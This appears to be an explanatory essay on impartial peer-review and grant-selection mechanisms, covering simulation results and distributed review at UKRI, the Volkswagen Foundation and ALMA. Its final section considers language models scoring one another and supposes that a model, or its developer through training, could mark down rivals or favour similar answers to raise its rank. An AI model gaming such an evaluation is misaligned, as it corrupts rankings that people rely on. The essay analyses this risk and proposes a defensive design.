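Nobody gains from lying, and when all three are honest the two best people always win. Alon and colleagues proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule that must fill both places can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible total. The lottery in the circle does not explain the difference, because it is used only if somebody lies or makes a mistake.

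One mistake is enough to give an agent who expects it a reason to lie. Suppose Ben is the best, followed by Ann and then Carla, but Ann believes Carla is better than Ben. If Ben honestly ranks Ann above Carla, the reports form a circle and he wins only two times in three. If he lies and ranks Carla above Ann, the order is Carla, Ben, Ann, and he wins for certain.

The three could also all report the true order upside down. The result would then be Carla, Ben, Ann, and none of them could gain by being the only one to switch to the truth, so lying may last as long as honesty. Amorós designed a mechanism of this kind for a jury made up of all the contestants, and Bloch and Olckers designed one for people who can rank only their neighbours in a social network. Both assume that the people who know the answer agree about it. That is more plausible for neighbours' wealth or colleagues' output than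 for the merit of research proposals, where even honest reviewers' reports could form a circle.

### Combining them with impartial mechanisms

Olckers and Walsh note that one mechanism can use impartiality, audits and rewards together. This helps because impartiality removes the stake that makes payments for agreement so expensive. If Ann sits on a jury and cannot win, she gains nothing by lowering Ben's rank, so the payment only has to make careful reading worth her time. At £10 for each pair of proposals, with eight proposals, a careful juror would earn about £190 and one who guessed about £140, if the other jurors read carefully. A jury of nine would cost about £1,700. Careful reading would thus earn a juror about £50 more than guessing, whereas in the earlier example the wish to see a deserving winner was worth £5.

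The reward has to be something other than the prize. If organisers rewarded a reviewer with a higher place in the same ranking, as NSF did, the reviewer's report would again affect their own result. Naghizadeh and Liu mention alternatives such as a lighter future reviewing load or limits on later submissions, but organisers would find it hard to know how much people value these.

Audits can deter the favouritism that impartiality does not prevent. An instructor could split a class in two, have each half grade the other, and hide in every pile a few scripts the instructor has already marked. Students could no longer raise their own rank by marking rivals down, so the penalty for an unfair mark would only have to outweigh the wish to help a friend. If the penalty came out of the student's own grade, the rule would no longer be strictly impartial, but students could avoid the penalty only by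 marking as the instructor did.

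## How do impartial mechanisms fare in real peer review?

In simulated grant competitions with honest reviewers, the better impartial mechanisms choose almost as many of the strongest proposals as top-k selection does. They do far better than worst-case guarantees such as one quarter, which must hold for any opinions the group might have. Funders have begun to use one of these mechanisms, which splits applicants into separate groups. Their published results so far cover speed and agreement among reviewers, not manipulation.

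### Simulated competitions

Aziz and colleagues based their 2019 simulations on the NSF pilot. They ran 1,000 competitions for each setting, with 130 applicants, five to 15 reviews per applicant, and 15 to 35 winners. Each competition had a true order of merit, and reviewers ranked their assigned proposals with random errors drawn from a *Mallows model*. In this model, each pair of proposals in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's relative probability by φ. With φ = 0 reviewers make no mistakes, and with φ = 1 they rank at random.

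Exact Dollar Partition uses the reports to set each group's number of places. In the setting closest to the pilot, with 30 winners, four groups and φ = 0.5, it chose on average about one more proposal from outside the top 30 than honest top-k selection did, and two more at worst. The ordinary partition mechanism, which gives every group the same number of places, missed about one more good proposal than Exact Dollar Partition did. Across all the settings, Exact Dollar Partition found up to five more of the best proposals than the ordinary version when the random groups were lopsided.

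The loss is small partly because no reviews have to be discarded. In the nomination models, organisers have to ignore nominations within a group, but a funder decides who reads what, so it can send every proposal to reviewers in other groups. The remaining loss comes from dividing the places between groups. If a funder splits 100 applicants randomly into two halves and awards 10 grants in each, even flawless reviewers would on average give one or two grants to proposals outside the top 20.

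Kurokawa and colleagues' lottery matched honest top-k selection whenever it made awards, but it did worse as the number of reviews rose because it became more likely to fund nobody. With 30 grants and no near misses, it funds nobody one time in seven if each applicant writes five reviews, and one time in three if each writes 15.

PeerNomination accepts a proposal when at least half of its reviewers nominate it. In 2020, Mattei and colleagues simulated it with 120 applicants and the same kind of errors. It found more of the best proposals than Exact Dollar Partition in most settings, and with nine reviews per proposal it approached honest top-k selection. With five reviews per proposal it did worse than Exact Dollar Partition, because each reviewer could nominate little more than one proposal. It usually accepted too many proposals, by less than one on average, but it kept an overall advantage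 when Exact Dollar Partition could choose equally many.

The 2023 version by Lev and colleagues added bad reviewers, who either ranked at random or tended to reverse the true order. Impartiality gives these reviewers no reason to improve, so a mechanism needs another way to handle them. With many random reviewers, plain PeerNomination chose only about a quarter as many winners as it should have, because nominations were scattered and proposals rarely got them from half their reviewers. Giving less weight to reviewers who disagreed with the others on their panels kept the number close to the target. When 40 per cent of reviewers tended to reverse the order, the weighted version found 34 per cent more of the best proposals than Exact Dollar Partition with the same number of winners. When all reviewers were accurate, weighting made the results slightly worse.

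Most of these tests used a review assignment that suits Exact Dollar Partition but may let reviewers influence the weights in their own favour. PeerNomination did slightly better with the assignment that prevents this. Lev and colleagues did not compare the weighted version with honest top-k selection.

### Simulated reviewers and real ones

The main simulations assumed very accurate reviewers. With φ = 0.5, a reviewer who ranked all 130 proposals would put only about 1.5 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

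Real reviewers disagree much more. *A year in metascience* (UK Metascience Unit, 2025), by a government team that tests ways of funding research, describes a trial in which applicants reviewed one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of their scores was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine, which implies about 0.2 for a single reviewer. If scores follow a bell curve, a single reviewer would order roughly a third of all pairs of applications differently from a very large panel.

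Aziz and colleagues found that errors made little difference until φ reached 0.95, when a reviewer ranks more than a fifth of pairs in the wrong order. Real reviewers seem to err even more often, so the loss of one winner in 30 may not apply to real grants.

The simulations also assume that reviewers are honest under top-k selection, even though it gives them a reason to lie. They therefore measure the accuracy lost by using an impartial mechanism, but not the accuracy gained by removing that reason. If applicants marked down strong rivals, as the students with the envelopes did, top-k selection would lose accuracy too, and it might lose more than one winner in 30.

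### The cost in expertise

In scientific reviewing, a ban on reviewing within a group also makes it harder to match papers with suitable reviewers, because the person who understands a paper best may be in the same group as its author. Conference organisers usually estimate how well a reviewer fits a paper by comparing the paper's text with the reviewer's own publications, and they choose the assignment with the highest total fit. The ban lowers the total fit they can achieve.

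Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla have each written a paper that needs one review. Ann is the only expert on Ben's paper, Ben on Carla's and Carla on Ann's. Any split into two groups puts two of them together, so one paper loses its expert and a third of the fit is lost. Dhull and colleagues generalise the example to r reviews per paper and show that no method of splitting the agents into two groups can guarantee more than (r + 1)/(2r + 1) of the best possible fit, or 4/7 for three reviews. They also give a method that achieves this guarantee.

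The loss is much smaller at real conferences. Dhull and colleagues used the 911 submissions to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Authors linked by joint papers have to stay on the same side, and dividing these clusters at random reduced the fit between reviewers and papers by 16.8 per cent. A method that considers which clusters are experts on each other's papers cut the loss to 11.7 per cent. Excusing the 53 authors with more than three papers from reviewing cut it to 8.9 per cent and reduced the difference in size between the two sides from 109 papers to one.

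Xu and colleagues measured a loss of about 11 per cent at the same conference, almost exactly what they found when they halved the reviewers and papers at random, ignoring authorship. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having half as many reviewers to choose from, and little from separating papers from their authors' collaborators. Each half of ICLR 2018 was about as large as the whole conference had been a year earlier. By this reasoning a bigger conference should lose less, provided that its authors still fall into separate clusters. The largest cluster at ICLR held 27 per cent of the papers in 2017 and 30 per cent in 2018. If it ever holds more than half, a balanced split will be impossible unless the organisers excuse some authors from reviewing.

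Using more groups can remove the loss when each agent has one paper. With three reviews per paper, each agent reviews three others and is reviewed by three others. At most six people must therefore be in a different group from that agent, so seven groups are always enough. Dhull and colleagues show that the organisers can choose the best assignment first and then form seven groups of nearly equal size that keep reviewers apart from the people they review. However, winners must then be chosen separately within each group, from about a seventh of the papers.

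Splits chosen for expertise are not random, so they might put the stronger papers on one side. Dhull and colleagues found no sign of this at ICLR 2018, where both sides had similar review scores and similar shares of accepted papers. This is somewhat reassuring about merging two separate rankings, but only 23 papers were given talks, the highest honour, and a few of those could easily land on the same side.

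The measure of fit is crude. It compares texts, and neither study shows how much worse reviews get when fit falls by a tenth.

### Funders

Funders call it *distributed peer review* when applicants assess one another's applications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, now runs it with a partition mechanism. *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies Distributed Peer Review* (2026) sets out the rules for one recent call. UKRI puts the applications in two pools, and each team scores six to ten applications from the other pool from 1 to 6. UKRI then ranks each pool separately by average score. According to the rules, the scores applicants give cannot affect the ranking of their own application.

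The funding decision is less well protected from manipulation than the ranking. UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers and may then choose among them to spread the money over research areas, regions and organisations. Suppose Ann's application is in the middle tier, and a better one on the same subject is in the top tier of the other pool. If Ann reviews the better one and her low score pushes it down, UKRI may fund hers instead to cover the subject. She would need to know a lot about the standings and UKRI's priorities to exploit this. UKRI could prevent it by setting the number of grants for each subject and pool in advance.

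UKRI also avoids having two reviewers assess each other's applications. Using two pools rules out rings of three as well, because a chain of reviews that switches pools at every step cannot return to its start in three steps, but a ring of four is still possible. UKRI (2025) used separate pools in the rules for a trial with early-career fellowships, and explicitly barred both pairs and rings of three.

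Independent moderators check the reviews and can advise UKRI to leave some out. An applicant who gives consistently low scores without clear justification, or whose reviews are consistently poor, may lose their own application. Strictly speaking, the rule is then no longer impartial, because applicants' reviews can affect whether they win a grant. But the penalty gives them a reason to read carefully, which an impartial rule alone does not. It does less to prevent favouritism. Reviewers can see who wrote each application, and a friend at another university is not an obvious conflict of interest. UKRI asks reviewers to declare such conflicts themselves.

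UKRI announced that from October 2026 it would extend distributed review to more calls that attract many applications, after trials by its social science and biology research councils. It is also working on the method with funders in the United States, Germany and Canada. The Research on Research Institute's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* reports a government plan to introduce distributed review at every UKRI research council. Applicants for time on Britain's public AI computers already review up to five rival applications each, according to the government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026.

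The evaluations have focused on questions other than honesty. In the Metascience Unit's trial, the process took about three months less than usual, and 84 per cent of the applicants surveyed said that it had expanded their knowledge of their field. The unit's summary does not report whether applicants marked down rivals. Separate pools should have removed one motive for doing so, but comparing applicants' scores with those of outside reviewers would test this directly. The unit also tried a lottery among fundable proposals near the cut-off, similar to the lottery of Kurokawa and colleagues, and concluded that there was too little evidence to call this a very effective tool.

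The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany has made something closer to that comparison. Since 2024, according to its *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*, applicants to its programme for new research in the humanities have reviewed one another's proposals, which a conventional panel also judges. The foundation uses both verdicts. *Applicants as reviewers*, an evaluation of the trial, covers 140 proposals and 323 applicants, who each reviewed four or five proposals. The applicants recommended ten proposals and the panel eleven, with only three in common. Two random lists of those lengths would share about one.

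This gap is not evidence of cheating, because the applicants did not agree among themselves either. Differences between reviewers accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between proposals for only 9 per cent. When the evaluators resampled the data 500 times, on average only 5.5 of the ten chosen proposals still won. This much randomness would hide the effect of a little strategic scoring, and it makes the accuracy lost through an impartial mechanism look minor.

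The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, which reduces the effect of a hostile score but doesn't make the ranking impartial. The parallel panel probably protects applicants better, since a proposal that rivals mark down still has a second chance. But it removes much of the saving in time and effort that makes distributed review attractive.

### Telescopes and conferences

Merrifield and Saari devised their scheme for telescope time, and observatories have since adopted distributed review. At ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, applicants rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* cites a 2026 analysis by Carpenter and Corvillón of more than 8,000 proposals over five rounds. In that analysis, applicants' rankings showed the same broad trends as those of the earlier expert panels and varied about as much as panel members' scores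 had before discussion.

Widespread attacks on the strongest proposals would probably have disturbed those trends, so this is mild evidence that such attacks did not happen. A few applicants near the cut-off could still have biased their rankings slightly without visibly changing the trends. ALMA began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. The European Southern Observatory also uses distributed review, and UKRI drew on the observatory's rules when writing its own.

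*Change the Funnel* reports that two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the language-processing conference ACL now require each submission to include an author who will review. ICLR and ACL accept only authors with a suitable record, and about a fifth of ICLR's submissions in 2026 had no such author. The conferences adopted the rule to find enough reviewers, but it also guarantees that many reviewers are competitors.

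The paper goes further and proposes that each submission name an author to sort short summaries of rival papers, ten at a time. Twenty of these readers would rank each paper, and the best papers would then receive full reviews. In the paper's simulations, this system accepts 95.5 per cent of the papers that rank between the top 3 and the top 10 per cent, compared with 74 per cent today. The simulated readers make random errors but do not try to help their own papers win, so the result applies only to honest authors.

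The number of applicants who could gain by marking down rivals depends largely on the size of the competition. The table uses Kurokawa and colleagues' result that the number of losing entries that could win this way is at most the number of entries each reviewer reads. It assumes that each competition ranked all its entries together by score.

| Competition | Entries | Entries per reviewer | Most entries that could gain |
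| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSF pilot, one group | 25 to 40 | 7 | 18 to 28% |
| Volkswagen Foundation | 140 | 4 or 5 | 4% |
| ALMA, one round | about 1,600 | 10 | 0.6% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | about 6 | 0.02% |
| Twelve language models | 12 | 11 | 92% |

The limit applies to each reviewer separately. The Volkswagen Foundation had, on average, more than two applicants per proposal, so team members who lied together could have had more influence than one reviewer acting alone. At conferences, senior reviewers make the final decisions and do not simply follow the scores.

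At a very large conference, a lone author has almost nothing to gain by marking down rivals, though no one can rule out being one of the few who would benefit. In a small grant call, a sizeable share of the applicants have a real motive to do so, and splitting them into groups loses little expertise if they all work on similar subjects.

The standard model also fits grant calls better than conferences in other ways. Most grant applicants have one entry and a strong interest in winning. Conference authors often have several papers and many co-authors, and they may meet the same people at the next deadline, which gives them reasons to trade favours. In both settings, reviewers disagree too much for a designer to rely on the rules in the previous section that require everyone to know who is best.

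### Language models that score one another

UKRI allows reviewers in its distributed scheme to use generative AI only to polish the wording of a review. It also plans to test, on past applications, whether AI would have made the same decisions as people. A model used this way does not compete for the grants, so it does not have the conflict of interest that arises when models rank one another.

In the 2026 study by Margalit and colleagues, described earlier, twelve models scored one another, with self-scores excluded. The limit in the table is so high because each model judged all eleven rivals. On a ten-point scale, a model that gave a rival 3 instead of 8 would lower that rival's average by 0.45 points. By doing this to every rival, it would, without scoring itself, overtake any that was less than 0.45 points ahead.

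Margalit and colleagues did not show that any model scored its rivals this way, and their study could hardly have detected it because the models were not trying to win.

When language models evaluate one another, the assumption that every agent wants to win may be wrong. A model may have no preference about its rank, and if the answers are anonymous, it may not be able to identify those of its strongest rivals. But its developer has a stake in the result and can use training to influence the scores it gives, so it may be more accurate to treat the developers as the agents. Several models from one developer would then resemble papers with a shared author, and a partition mechanism should put them in the same group.

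A model may also favour answers that resemble its own for reasons unrelated to winning. Impartiality would stop this bias from raising the model's own rank, but it could still raise the ranks of other models with a similar style.

Organisers of such a ranking have an advantage over most funders, because a leaderboard can show ties. For each pair of models, they could compare the average scores given by the other ten, as Holzman and Moulin's plurality with default does with nominations. A model's place would be one plus the number of rivals that beat it. Its own scores would never count in its comparisons, so it could not change its place. The same ten judges would score both models in a pair, so a harsh judge would lower both averages. Two models might share first place, or the comparisons might form a circle in which nobody comes first. Either result would be awkward for a prize, but a leaderboard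 can report it. A developer who also cares which rival comes second would still have a reason to distort the scores.
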